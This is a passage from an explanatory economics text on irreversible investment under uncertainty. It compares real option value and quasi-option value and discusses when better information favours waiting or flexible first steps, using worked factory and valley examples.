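- ***F*(*V*∗) = *V*∗ − *I*.** When the firm invests, it gives up the opportunity and receives the project's value minus its cost. Economists call this condition value matching.
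- ***F*′(*V*∗) = 1.** At the threshold, another dollar of project value adds a dollar to the value of the opportunity, just as it adds a dollar to the gain from investing. This is the smooth-pasting condition. If the two graphs met at an angle, the firm could do better with a different threshold.

The solution has the form *F* = *aV*^*b*. Substituting it into the differential equation leaves a quadratic equation for *b*:

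½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − δ)*b* − *r* = 0

One of its two solutions is negative. It would make the opportunity more valuable as the project became worthless, so the first boundary condition excludes it. The other solution is greater than 1 whenever the payout rate is positive:

*b* = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √([(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²)

The second and third conditions become *a*(*V*∗)^*b* = *V*∗ − *I* and *ab*(*V*∗)^(*b* − 1) = 1. Dividing the first by the second gives *V*∗/*b* = *V*∗ − *I*, and therefore

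*V*∗ = *I* · *b*/(*b* − 1)

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. The terms with *r* − δ disappear, and 2*r*/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2. So *b* = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost. A firm should not build a $1 million factory until it is worth $2 million. The table gives the threshold for other values, with the interest rate still at 4 percent. It also gives the value of the opportunity when the project is worth its cost and so has an NPV of zero.

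| Volatility | Threshold as a multiple of cost, payout rate 4% | Opportunity per $1 of cost at zero NPV, payout rate 4% | Threshold as a multiple of cost, payout rate 8% | Opportunity per $1 of cost at zero NPV, payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | $0.13 | 1.1 | $0.04 |
| 20% | 2.0 | $0.25 | 1.4 | $0.12 |
| 30% | 2.8 | $0.36 | 1.8 | $0.21 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 20 and 30 percent conservative for many projects. Under McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb for a firm that is indifferent to risk, the threshold for investing is twice the cost if the project has no expected growth and the variance σ² equals the interest rate. Waiting can be worthwhile even for a project in decline. With an interest rate of 2 percent and a variance of 0.02, the opportunity to invest in a project that is losing 5 percent of its value a year is worth 6.3 cents per dollar of cost, even if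 its NPV is zero.

### A larger gain or an earlier one

The threshold can also be explained without a riskless portfolio. A higher threshold guarantees the firm a larger gain when it invests, but the firm will probably have to wait longer. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the best threshold as the one that balances these two effects. McDonald and Siegel's original derivation was similar. They calculated the expected present value of the gain for any threshold, then found the threshold that maximized it.

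If the project is worth *V*₀ today, a dollar received when the project's value first reaches *V* has an expected present value of (*V*₀/*V*)^*b*. The next table applies this formula, with *b* = 2, to a factory that costs $1 million to build and is worth $1 million today.

| Build when the factory is worth | Gain at that time | Present value of $1 received then | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
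| $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.44 | $222,000 |
| $2 million | $1 million | $0.25 | $250,000 |
| $3 million | $2 million | $0.11 | $222,000 |

The present values are low partly because the factory may never become that valuable. If its expected growth is zero, its value has an even chance of never doubling, in which case a firm following the best plan never builds.

The best threshold does not depend on where the project's value starts. If the factory were already worth $1.5 million, building at once would gain the firm $500,000. Waiting for $2 million would be worth $1 million × (1.5/2)² = $562,500, so the firm should still wait.

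Dixit and colleagues point out that a monopolist solves the same problem when setting a price. A higher price brings more profit per sale but fewer sales, and the best markup depends on how sensitive demand is to price. In the investment problem, raising the threshold by 1 percent lowers the present value of a dollar by about *b* percent, so *b* corresponds to the sensitivity of demand. The formula (*V*∗ − *I*)/*V*∗ = 1/*b* is the standard rule for a monopolist's markup, with the investment cost in place of the production cost.

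Maoz objected that this explanation fits only projects with a single payoff. For a project that earns profits over time, Maoz argued, delay gives up some of those profits in exchange for paying the cost later. The two descriptions lead to the same threshold, but Maoz's makes the connection with Bernanke's rule easier to see. Rearranging the formulas above gives

δ*V*∗ = *rI* + ½σ²*bI*

The left side is the yearly income the firm would lose by waiting when the project's value reaches the threshold. The first term on the right is the interest the firm saves by not yet paying the cost. The second is the value of continuing to watch before committing. For the $1 million factory with a threshold of $2 million, the lost income is $80,000 a year, the interest is $40,000, and the remaining $40,000 is the value of watching.

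If the firm could recover its whole investment at any time, the last term would disappear, just as free restoration removed the reason to wait at the valley. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) shows that the firm should then invest whenever current revenue covers interest and depreciation, and sell whenever it does not.

### Solving the problem without a matching asset

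The riskless portfolio requires an asset, or a changing mix of assets, whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Pindyck expects such an asset or mix to exist for most commodities, but perhaps not for a new product unlike any already on the market. Without one, the firm can use dynamic programming. At each moment, it compares the gain from investing now with the expected value of waiting slightly longer and deciding again.

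An opportunity pays nothing while the firm waits, so the whole return has to come from growth in its value. If the firm requires a return of ρ, then ρ*F* *dt* must equal the expected change in *F*. Itô's lemma turns this into almost the same differential equation as before:

½σ²*V*²*F*″ + (ρ − δ)*VF*′ − ρ*F* = 0

The only difference is that ρ replaces the riskless rate *r*. The boundary conditions and the threshold formula stay the same. Option pricing takes its rate from the market, but in dynamic programming the firm has to choose the discount rate itself.

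With either method, the effect of a change in interest rates depends on what else changes. Suppose the interest rate rises from 4 to 6 percent in the case with a threshold of 2.0. If the payout rate stays at 4 percent, as Pindyck assumes, the threshold rises to about 2.4, because postponing the cost saves more. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth constant, so the payout rate also rises to 6 percent. Waiting then means forgoing larger payouts, and the threshold falls to about 1.8.

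### Why uncertainty raises the value of the opportunity but reduces investment

Greater volatility makes both large rises and large falls in a project's value more likely. A firm that has not yet invested benefits from the rises, but a large fall does it no more harm than a small one because it does not have to invest after either. The option to invest therefore becomes more valuable. The gain from investing today, *V* − *I*, stays the same, but the firm now gives up a more valuable option by investing, so it should wait until the project's value is higher.

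This argument does not depend on risk aversion, which can even work against part of it. McDonald and Siegel explain that if a project's value tends to move with the stock market, greater volatility may also raise the return investors demand, which can make the opportunity less valuable.

In a more detailed model by Pindyck, the two effects diverge. A factory costs 100 to build and makes one unit a year at a running cost of 10. The price of the product follows a geometric Brownian motion, and the firm can stop and restart production for free. The interest and payout rates are again 4 percent. Pindyck calculated the prices in the last column, and those in the middle column follow from his formula for the factory's value.

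| Volatility of the price | Price at which the factory is worth its cost | Price at which the firm should build |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 34.9 |

Volatility makes the factory more valuable, because the firm can produce when the price is high and stop when it is low. At 40 percent volatility, the factory is worth what it costs to build even when the price is too low to cover running costs. A firm using the NPV rule would therefore build at lower prices as uncertainty grew. Under the correct rule, it would wait for higher prices, because uncertainty raises the value of waiting more than it raises the value of the factory.

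At a price of 23.8, the factory is worth about 380, nearly four times its cost, even though the price has the same 20 percent volatility as the project's value in the simpler model. Because running costs are fixed, a given percentage change in the price causes a larger percentage change in profit. The rule of waiting until a project is worth twice its cost therefore applies only when the project's own value has 20 percent volatility and the other assumptions hold.

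Pindyck sees the same pattern in the oil industry of the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen, but uncertainty about future prices had grown. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land with oil, while spending less on developing it. Lower oil prices alone could explain the fall in development spending, but they would also have made leases cheaper, so the high price of leases is the better evidence for the theory.

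Greater uncertainty raises the investment threshold, but it can also make investment more likely, because a more volatile value has a better chance of reaching a distant threshold. Sarkar (2000) showed this in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*. Suppose a project is worth 90 percent of its cost and has no expected growth, with interest and payout rates of 4 percent. Without volatility, its value never changes and the firm never invests. The probability of investing within ten years is about 12 percent at a volatility of 10 percent, rises to 13 percent at 20 percent, and falls to 11 percent at 40 percent. *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?* also finds that the effect can go either way, depending on the model and its parameters, and cautions that a probability is not the best measure of investment.

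## Choosing between quasi-option value and real option value

The widget factory has a real option value of $86 and a quasi-option value of $114. Both figures start from the $386 that waiting is worth to a firm that will know next year's price when it decides. The real option value is what remains after subtracting the $300 from building now. For the quasi-option value, the amount to subtract is what waiting would be worth if the firm still had to decide next year without knowing the new price. It would then expect a price of $100 and build for an expected gain of $300, which is worth $273 today. (Amounts are rounded to the nearest dollar, so some sums are off by one.)

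An analyst who uses quasi-option value in a decision rule meant for real option value, or the reverse, can recommend building too early. Economists disagreed for several years about whether the two measures differed.

### The claim that the two values are equal

Fisher argued in a 1997 working paper, which a journal published in 2000, that quasi-option value and real option value are equivalent. If he was right, environmental economists could borrow freely from the much larger literature on investment, including the theory of call options.

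His proof used the notation from the valley: *V*(1) is the value of developing now, *V̂*(0) the value of preserving now and learning before the next choice, and *V*∗(0) the value of preserving now and learning nothing. Fisher wrote the real option value as

max{*V*(1), *V̂*(0)} − max{*V*(1), *V*∗(0)}

He then stated that the terms common to both parts vanish in the subtraction. That left *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0), the quasi-option value.

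But *V*(1) is inside two different maxima, so it does not necessarily cancel. For the factory, the expression is max{300, 386} − max{300, 273} = 386 − 300 = 86. Cancelling the 300s wrongly gives 386 − 273 = 114. Fisher's step is valid only if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning.

Fisher also changed the baseline. Dixit and Pindyck compare a flexible firm with one that must invest now or never, so the second maximum should contain the value of never investing. Fisher used *V*∗(0) instead, because a planner who preserves a valley today can still develop it later. This makes no difference for the factory, since building now is worth more than either $273 or nothing. It matters if a project would do better with a later start. In the version of the valley project that loses 2 in the first period, developing now and never developing are each worth 8, while preserving now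 is worth 10 without learning and 14 with it. The real option value is 14 − 8 = 6, but Fisher's baseline gives 14 − 10 = 4.

The same case counts against Fisher's verbal argument that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The planner would still gain 2 of the 6 without learning anything, by avoiding the first-period loss.

Like Fisher, Coggins and Ramezani treated the two measures as identical in a 1998 article, according to *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"*.

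### The refutation and the special cases

Mensink and Requate (2003) rebutted this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, which appeared first as a working paper and then, in 2005, as a journal article. They split real option value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value". The latter is what the decision-maker gains or loses by postponing without learning, *V*∗(0) − *V*(1). For the factory, the pure postponement value is 273 − 300 = −27. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 114 gives the real option value of $86, after rounding.

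These two numbers also appeared in Bernanke's rule, as the expected loss from a mistaken investment ($114) and the net cost of a year's delay ($27). Applying the rule to the factory therefore means comparing the quasi-option value with the cost of postponing without learning.

Mensink and Requate's formula holds if waiting with learning is the best plan and acting now is better than never acting. Fisher published a one-page reply in the same journal issue. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), he conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases.

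Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) identified those cases in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* They defended Fisher in part, suggesting that he had tacitly assumed a planner who would preserve the site in the first period with or without learning. His cancellation is correct on that assumption, but their equations also require the baseline for not acting to equal *V*∗(0), so that a chance to act later without new information adds nothing to the value of never acting. This condition is necessary, though their concluding remarks omit it. In the valley project that loses 2 at first, the planner would preserve with or without learning, but the two values still differ, at 6 and 4.

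### Three ways of valuing postponement

The general relation comes from Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, a working paper that a journal published the next year as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). Traeger values the decision not to act today in three situations:

- With learning, the decision-maker can act later and will know more by then. This is *V̂*(0), or $386 for the factory.
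- Without learning, the decision-maker can act later but will know no more than today. This is *V*∗(0), or $273.
- In the now-or-never case, the decision-maker can never act later. Call this value *N*. For the factory it is zero.

Acting now is worth *V*(1) in all three situations, because it leaves nothing to choose later. The NPV is *V*(1) − *N*. The three option values, with abbreviations for use in formulas, are:

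- Quasi-option value: QOV = *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0)
- Simple option value: SOV = *V*∗(0) − *N*
- Real option value: ROV = max{*V*(1), *V̂*(0)} − max{*V*(1), *N*}

Like quasi-option value, the other two cannot be negative, because someone with the option to act later doesn't have to use it. Quasi-option value and simple option value add up to *V̂*(0) − *N*, the full advantage of waiting over never acting. For the factory, that is $114 + $273, or $386.

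### Two decision rules

The gain from waiting instead of acting now is *V̂*(0) − *V*(1). Subtracting *N* from both terms turns this into QOV + SOV − NPV, which gives a rule based on quasi-option value:

- Act now if the NPV is greater than QOV + SOV.
- Postpone if the NPV is less than QOV + SOV.

If the two sides are equal, the timing doesn't matter. The factory's NPV of $300 is less than $386, so the firm should wait.

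Traeger's other rule uses real option value and the sign of the NPV:

- Postpone if the ROV is positive.
- Act now if the ROV is zero and the NPV is positive.
- Never act if the ROV is zero and the NPV is zero or negative.

A real option value of zero can mean either that a firm should build at once or that it should drop the project. Real option value is what the right to wait adds to the firm's best now-or-never choice. If the NPV is positive, that choice is to build, and the real option value is zero if waiting adds nothing. If the NPV is negative, that choice is never to build, and the real option value is zero only if no possible news would make the project worthwhile.

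Changing the cost of the widget factory produces each of these results.

| Cost of the factory | NPV | SOV | QOV | ROV | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $500 | $455 | $23 | $0 | Build now |
| $800 | $300 | $273 | $114 | $86 | Wait |
| $1,200 | −$100 | $0 | $205 | $205 | Wait |
| $1,700 | −$600 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Never build |

At a cost of $1,700, even the high price would leave the factory worth only $1,650, so the firm has nothing to wait for.

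Traeger's general relation between the measures can be written as

ROV = max{QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0}, 0}

The inner maximum keeps a negative NPV from adding to the real option value. At a cost of $1,200, waiting is worth $305 more than building now, but $100 of this is the loss from building now, which a firm without the right to wait could also avoid by never building. The real option value is therefore $205.

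### Subtracting the wrong amount

A common error is to calculate the NPV in the usual way, relative to never acting, and subtract only the quasi-option value. For the $800 factory, this gives $300 − $114 = $186, which seems to justify building now. The calculation leaves out the simple option value of $273. A firm that waits does not give up the whole NPV, because it can still build next year.

An NPV above the quasi-option value is necessary for acting now, as Traeger points out, but it is not sufficient. A firm that treated it as sufficient would build at once at any cost up to about $928, although it should do so only below $642.

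The error is easy to make because Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a correction to a naive comparison. In their comparison, however, the alternative to developing now is to preserve the site and choose again later without new information. For the factory, building now is worth only $300 − $273 = $27 more than waiting without new information. Subtracting the quasi-option value of $114 from $27 gives −$87, so the right decision is to wait.

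Subtracting the real option value from the NPV is also wrong. For the factory, this would give 300 − 86 = $214, which again seems to favor building. The $86 is the gain from waiting after the $300 has already been subtracted, so any positive real option value is a reason to wait. When Pindyck counts the lost option as part of the cost of investing, he uses its full value of $386.

The OECD chapter, though official guidance, adds to the confusion. It cites Traeger for the distinction between the two measures but concludes that economists came to recognize them as the same. The chapter's formula for "quasi-option value" uses the now-or-never baseline, so analysts should compare the result with zero, not with the NPV.

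### How the discount rate can decide the matter

In another of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to bring benefits of 4 or 0. The decision-maker can start it now, or wait one period and learn the benefits before deciding. The discount factor β is the value today of 1 received next period.

Starting now has an NPV of ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. Postponing without learning yields the same expected gain one period later, so the simple option value is β. With learning, the decision-maker starts the project only if it will succeed, which is worth ½ × (4 − 1) × β = 1.5β. The quasi-option value is the difference between these last two values, 0.5β.

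Postponing is better if 1.5β is greater than 1, which means β must exceed two thirds. With a β of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and the real option value is 0.35. With a β of 0.5, waiting is worth 0.75, the real option value is zero, and the decision-maker should start now. If the period lasts ten years, a β of two thirds corresponds to a discount rate of about 4.1 percent a year, so two analysts using ordinary discount rates could reach opposite conclusions.

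The quasi-option value in this example never exceeds 0.5, so someone who compared only that value with the NPV of 1 would start the project immediately at every discount rate.

If success brought benefits of 2 instead of 4, the NPV and the simple option value would both be zero. The quasi-option value and the real option value would both equal 0.5β, and waiting would be better at any discount rate because delay would not postpone any expected gain.

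### Which measure to use

Traeger considers real option value the more straightforward measure for deciding whether to wait. Quasi-option value and simple option value together are more useful for explaining the decision, since they measure the gain from learning and the cost of delay separately. Each measure is also a price that someone might pay, as in the example of the $800 factory.

| Situation | What the firm should pay for | Most it should pay | Measure |
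|---|---|---|---|
| The firm cannot build this year but can next year | Knowing next year's price before deciding | $114 | Quasi-option value |
| The firm has no right to build, and will not know next year's price before deciding | The right to build next year | $273 | Simple option value |
| The firm's right to build expires today | A one-year extension, with the new price known before it decides | $86 | Real option value |

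*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, the 2015 paper that reported Fisher's concession, restates both measures in option traders' terms. The holder of an American option can exercise it at any time until it expires, and the holder of a European option only on the expiry date. An option's intrinsic value is what the holder would gain by exercising it now, or zero if exercising would lose money. The rest of the option's value is its time value. The right to build the factory is worth $386 and has an intrinsic value of $300, so its time value is $86. Real option value is thus the time value of an ordinary American call.

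Quasi-option value corresponds to the less valuable of a European call and a European put. The call is the right to buy the factory next year for $800, and is worth $386. The put is the right to sell such a factory next year for $800. It pays $250 if the widget price falls and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $114 today. Traders call a contract worth the lesser of the two a dealer's choice chooser option, because the seller decides whether it becomes a put or a call.

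A firm without new information can do no better than decide today whether to build next year. A commitment to build is worth the call minus the put, or $273. If the commitment is worth making, learning adds the value of the put, which is the value of avoiding a bad purchase. If it is not, the uninformed firm will do nothing, and learning adds the value of the call. Quasi-option value is therefore highest when the uninformed firm would be indifferent between building next year and never building. For the factory, this happens at a cost of $1,100, where quasi-option value is $250.

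*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* recommends real option value for applied work, partly because quasi-option value does not respond to current earnings. If the factory could earn an extra $50 this year, the real option value would fall from $86 to $36, but the quasi-option value would stay at $114. This is a serious defect in a decision rule, but not in a measure of what research is worth during a delay that will happen anyway. A stronger objection is that quasi-option value needs a fixed date for the later decision, which McDonald and Siegel's firm lacks because it can invest at any time.

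The same paper criticizes Hanemann for claiming that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. That criticism depends on equating the value of information with real option value, and the two can differ. In the valley project that loses 2 at first, the value of information and the quasi-option value are both 4, which is consistent with Hanemann's result, while the real option value is 6.

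All these relations assume a single decision-maker. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, examined decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what others do. They found that real option value and the expected value of information, which are equal in their standard model, are no longer equal in such a game. Quasi-option value is also harder to define there, and they reinterpret it as the change in the surplus from conservation caused by the prospect of information.

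## Deciding how much to commit when commitment comes in degrees

A government can flood part of a valley, and a firm can build a small factory instead of a large one. The rules so far compare only acting and waiting. In that comparison, better information always favors waiting, because it can raise the value of a preserved site but not that of a developed one. This argument can fail when partial development is possible. A half-developed valley still leaves the planner something to decide, so learning raises its value too, sometimes by more than it raises the value of an untouched valley. Besides limiting later choices, the amount developed today may directly change later payoffs.

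Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define the effect for a continuous choice. Let *x̂* be the first step that leaves the most freedom later. Let *x*₊ be the best first step for someone who expects better information, and *x*₋ the best for someone who expects worse information. The irreversibility effect holds if

|*x*₊ − *x̂*| ≤ |*x*₋ − *x̂*|

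Suppose *x* is the share of a valley to develop. Then *x̂* is zero, and the effect means that a planner who expects to learn more develops no more of the valley than one who expects to learn less.

### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a test for which way better information moves the first step. A decision-maker chooses *x*, receives some news, revises the probabilities *p* of the possible states *z*, and then makes a second choice *y* from those that *x* has left open. The best expected payoff, given *x* and the revised probabilities, is

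*J*(*x*, *p*) = max over *y* of Σ *p*ᵢ *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*ᵢ)

The slope *J*ₓ is what a little more initial commitment adds to this payoff. If *J* is concave in *x* and there is a single best first step, then:

- If *J*ₓ is concave in *p*, better information lowers the best initial commitment or leaves it unchanged.
- If *J*ₓ is convex in *p*, better information raises it or leaves it unchanged.
- If *J*ₓ is neither, the direction depends on the information.

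The proof again rests on Jensen's inequality. Better information spreads the revised probabilities further apart, but their average still equals the initial probabilities. The average of a concave function falls when its inputs spread out, so the last unit of commitment is worth less and the decision-maker should commit less.

Suppose that developing a share *d* of a valley earns 80*d* − 50*d*² million dollars in the first period. In the second period, the planner can raise the developed share to *D* but cannot reduce it, and earns *aD* − 50*D*² million dollars, where *a* is equally likely to be 20 or 80. A planner who will learn *a* before the second choice should develop 60 percent of the valley now, compared with 65 percent for one who won't.

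To see why, take a planner who has developed 65 percent and considers one more percentage point. The extra point would earn $150,000 in the first period. Without learning, it would also lose an expected $150,000 in the second, so 65 percent is the right place to stop. With learning, if *a* is 80, the planner will want to develop 80 percent anyway, and the extra point makes no difference. If *a* is 20, the planner will want only 20 percent, and the extra point loses $450,000. The expected loss is $225,000, which exceeds the $150,000 gain, so the planner should stop earlier.

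In symbols, *J*ₓ = 80 − 100*d* + min{0, *m* − 100*d*}, where *m* is the expected value of *a* after the news. The minimum makes *J*ₓ concave in the probabilities. If *a* could only be 40 or 60, both planners would develop 65 percent, because they would wish they had developed less after either finding. Epstein found the same pattern in a model of paving farmland for highways. Combining two messages into one changes the initial amount of paving only if the planner would regret some of it after one message but not after the other.

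### Payoffs with more than one peak

In the valley example, the first step affects later payoffs only by limiting later choices. For such problems, Freixas and Laffont (1984) showed in *On the Irreversibility Effect* that the effect holds if the first-period benefit plus the best expected later payoff is strictly quasi-concave in the first step. This means that the total has a single peak, with no dips or flat stretches on the way up.

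An invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. A valley has two tracts. The planner can develop a wild tract later but cannot restore a developed one. Keeping one tract wild in the first period costs 1 in lost earnings, and keeping both costs 3. Two states are equally likely, and the final payoffs are as follows.

| Tracts wild at the end | Payoff in state A | Payoff in state B | Average |
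|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| One | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without learning, keeping no tracts, one or both is worth 5, 4 and 6 respectively, so the planner should keep both. With learning, the values are 5, 9 and 7, so the planner should keep only one. Better information therefore leads to more development at the start. Keeping both tracts gives an uninformed planner a safe choice, which an informed planner hardly needs. The dip from 5 to 4 before the rise to 6 violates Freixas and Laffont's condition.

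### Spending more because the future looks better

Epstein's best-known exception does not require such odd payoffs. A person divides their wealth among spending in three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so spending is the irreversible step. Savings carried from the second period to the third earn an uncertain return, and the person may learn something about that return before deciding how much to carry over.

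The answer depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes gambles over a given percentage of their consumption. In Epstein's model, the same number measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. The table applies the model to someone who has $100,000, does not discount the future and earns no interest on savings in the first period. The later investment is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value.

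| Relative risk aversion | Spend now, if learning nothing | Spend now, if the return will be known in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $28,100 | $26,200 |
| 1 | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| 2 | $28,900 | $29,700 |

Knowing the return lets the person allocate savings better, which makes the later periods more valuable on average. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 wants to even out consumption, so they consume part of that gain today, while someone at 0.5 cares more about total consumption and saves more in case the return turns out to be high.

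### Prudence and risk aversion

The dividing line of 1 appears again in a model of a product that may prove toxic. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, assumed that the damage depends on accumulated consumption, as with a pollutant that builds up. Society chooses consumption *c*₁, learns something about the damage *x* per unit, and then chooses *c*₂. Its later utility is *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)), where δ is the share of the early consumption that is still toxic. Their condition compares two properties of *v*:

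- Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much society dislikes a gamble of a given size.
- Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more it saves when its future income becomes riskier.

Better information reduces early consumption if absolute prudence, *P*, is at least twice absolute risk aversion, *A*. If relative risk aversion is constant at γ, then *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1.

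Information has two opposing effects on consumption today. It lets society consume more later on average, which is a reason to consume more today, and risk aversion determines how strong this reason is. But later consumption will also vary more with the news, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues proved that the condition *P* ≥ 2*A* determines which effect is larger for small risks, for damage with only two possible levels, and for utility functions in which 1/*A* is a linear function of consumption. For any other utility function, they showed that which effect is larger also depends on the risk and the information.

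None of this requires irreversibility. The same condition is still sufficient for caution under the added constraint that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, raising the accuracy of a scientific signal from 50 to 70 percent lowered the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it.

### Are the exceptions special?

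Narain and colleagues replied that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than these results suggest, because the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Freixas and Laffont had supported their claim of necessity with an example in which later benefits rise and fall in waves. When Narain and colleagues replaced part of the wave with a straight rising line, the effect held, even though the total benefit still had more than one peak.

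They similarly objected that the prudence condition establishes the curvature of *J*ₓ, which Epstein's theorem makes sufficient for the effect but not necessary. This is right for a single problem with a given source of information. For example, in one of Gollier and colleagues' own simulations, with γ = 2 and the constraint, early consumption fell slightly as accuracy passed about 58 percent, though it rose again around 68 percent. But a guarantee that covers every possible source of information requires more. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, proved that only an exceptional class of payoff functions allows one, and *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) likewise concludes that the class appears to be restricted. The objection also doesn't help where *J*ₓ is convex, because Epstein's theorem then implies more commitment.

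Whether better information favors flexibility depends partly on how flexibility is defined. In one of Epstein's models, a firm orders machines first and hires workers later, after news about the price of its product. Better information reduces the order if workers can easily replace machines and increases it if they cannot. Epstein took this result as ambiguous. Narain and colleagues measured flexibility by the range of output the firm can still reach, and found that the smaller order leaves a wider range in the first case, while the larger order does so in the second. By that measure, better information always moves the firm toward flexibility. The drawback is that a manager has to work out which order is the flexible one before applying the principle. Salanié and Treich are more skeptical. Their results suggest that learning can favor first steps that leave fewer later choices within reach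 at a given cost, because a better-informed decision-maker makes fewer mistakes and can tolerate more expensive ones.

Narain and colleagues accept two violations as real, payoffs with several peaks and the savings problem, but consider both special. Most economic models rule out the first. To study the second, Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separated risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time. The effect failed only when people were unwilling to shift consumption, whatever their risk aversion. A firm or agency that just adds up discounted benefits is perfectly willing to shift them over time, so the exception does not apply to it.

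The reversal is harder to dismiss when a whole society is choosing its consumption. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and in their model any value above 1 reverses the result when the constraint does not bind. Gollier and Treich later wrote that the advice to preserve flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of such effects.

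### Firms that can expand and resell

Many investments are only partly irreversible. Salanié and Treich show that the irreversibility effect may disappear when reversal is possible at a smoothly rising adjustment cost rather than strictly banned. Suppose an investor's later return is proportional to the final holding, and the cost of changing the holding depends only on the size of the change. The best change then depends on the news but not on the starting amount. Information is therefore worth the same whatever the starting amount, so the prospect of receiving it does not affect how much to invest at first.

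Firms usually face a different kind of cost, a gap between the price of new equipment and its resale price. In the two-period model of Abel and colleagues, a firm that buys a machine gains an option to resell it, which is a put. It also gives up the option to buy that machine later, which is a call. The firm should buy machines until

*N* = *b* − *P*′ + *C*′

Here *b* is today's price and *N* is the expected present value of the last machine's returns if the firm could never buy or sell again. *P*′ and *C*′ are the present values of the put and the call on that machine.

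Suppose a machine costs $100 and lasts two years, and there is no discounting. If the firm owns *K* machines, the last one earns 60 − *K* dollars this year. Next year it earns either 160 − *K* or 40 − *K*, with equal odds. In the last column, the two possibilities are further apart, at 170 − *K* and 30 − *K*, but their average is the same.

| What the firm can do next year | Machines to buy now | Machines to buy now, with more uncertainty |
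|---|---|---|
| Neither buy nor sell | 30 | 30 |
| Buy at $100 | 20 | 17 |
| Sell at $40 | 40 | 43 |
| Buy at $100 or sell at $40 | 30 | 30 |

A firm that can buy more machines later but can't resell them stops at 20. The last one has expected returns of $40 this year and $80 next year, $20 more than it costs. But there is an even chance that it will earn $140 next year, when the firm could have bought it for $100, so buying it now gives up a call worth $20. A firm that can resell machines but can't buy more later goes on to 40. The last one earns $80 on average, $20 less than it costs, but there is an even chance that it will earn nothing next year and the firm will sell it for $40, so the put adds $20. For a firm with both options and 30 machines, the put and the call are worth $15 each and cancel out.

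The first row shows that irreversibility alone does not reduce investment. The firm in that row can never resell, but the ordinary NPV rule still gives the right answer because the firm cannot buy later either. Dixit and Pindyck (1997) explain in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* that the chance to expand creates the call option, and irreversibility only removes the put option that would work against it. The investment thresholds that McDonald and Siegel derived therefore exceed the cost only because a firm that waits can still invest later.

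Greater uncertainty makes both options more valuable, so it can raise or lower investment overall. In the last row it has no effect, because the firm will buy after good news and sell after bad news. An extra machine will therefore be worth $100 or $40 to it next year, however extreme the news. Abel and colleagues' "Goldilocks principle" is that changes matter only in the middle range of outcomes, where the firm would neither buy nor sell. Bernanke's rule that only bad news matters is the special case in which the firm can expand freely but never resell.

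The option to expand later and the option to resell need not be equally important. Dixit and Pindyck calculated the level of demand at which a firm should add capacity when a unit costs 3 new and resells for 1, with 40 percent volatility. On their scale, the threshold is 6.6 if both prices stay constant. If the purchase price will rise by 20 percent a year, waiting to expand becomes expensive and the threshold drops to 3.1. If the resale price will fall by 20 percent a year, the threshold rises only to 6.7, because a firm about to expand is unlikely to want to sell for a long time.

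## Recognising decisions in which waiting is a mistake

A firm that postpones building a factory usually loses some income but can still build it later, just as a planner who preserves a valley can still develop it. The rules that favor waiting depend on delay keeping the choice open in this way. They can be wrong if delay does permanent harm, if the opportunity may not last, or if nobody will learn anything until someone acts.

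### When delay cannot be undone either

A lake that takes in too much sewage fills with algae and loses its trout. Treating the sewage later lowers the nutrient level, but the trout may never return, because another species may have replaced them. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, called failing to prevent such damage a "sin of omission". A town that treats its sewage can stop if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it waits and the lake turns out to have been close to collapse, it may be too late to act.

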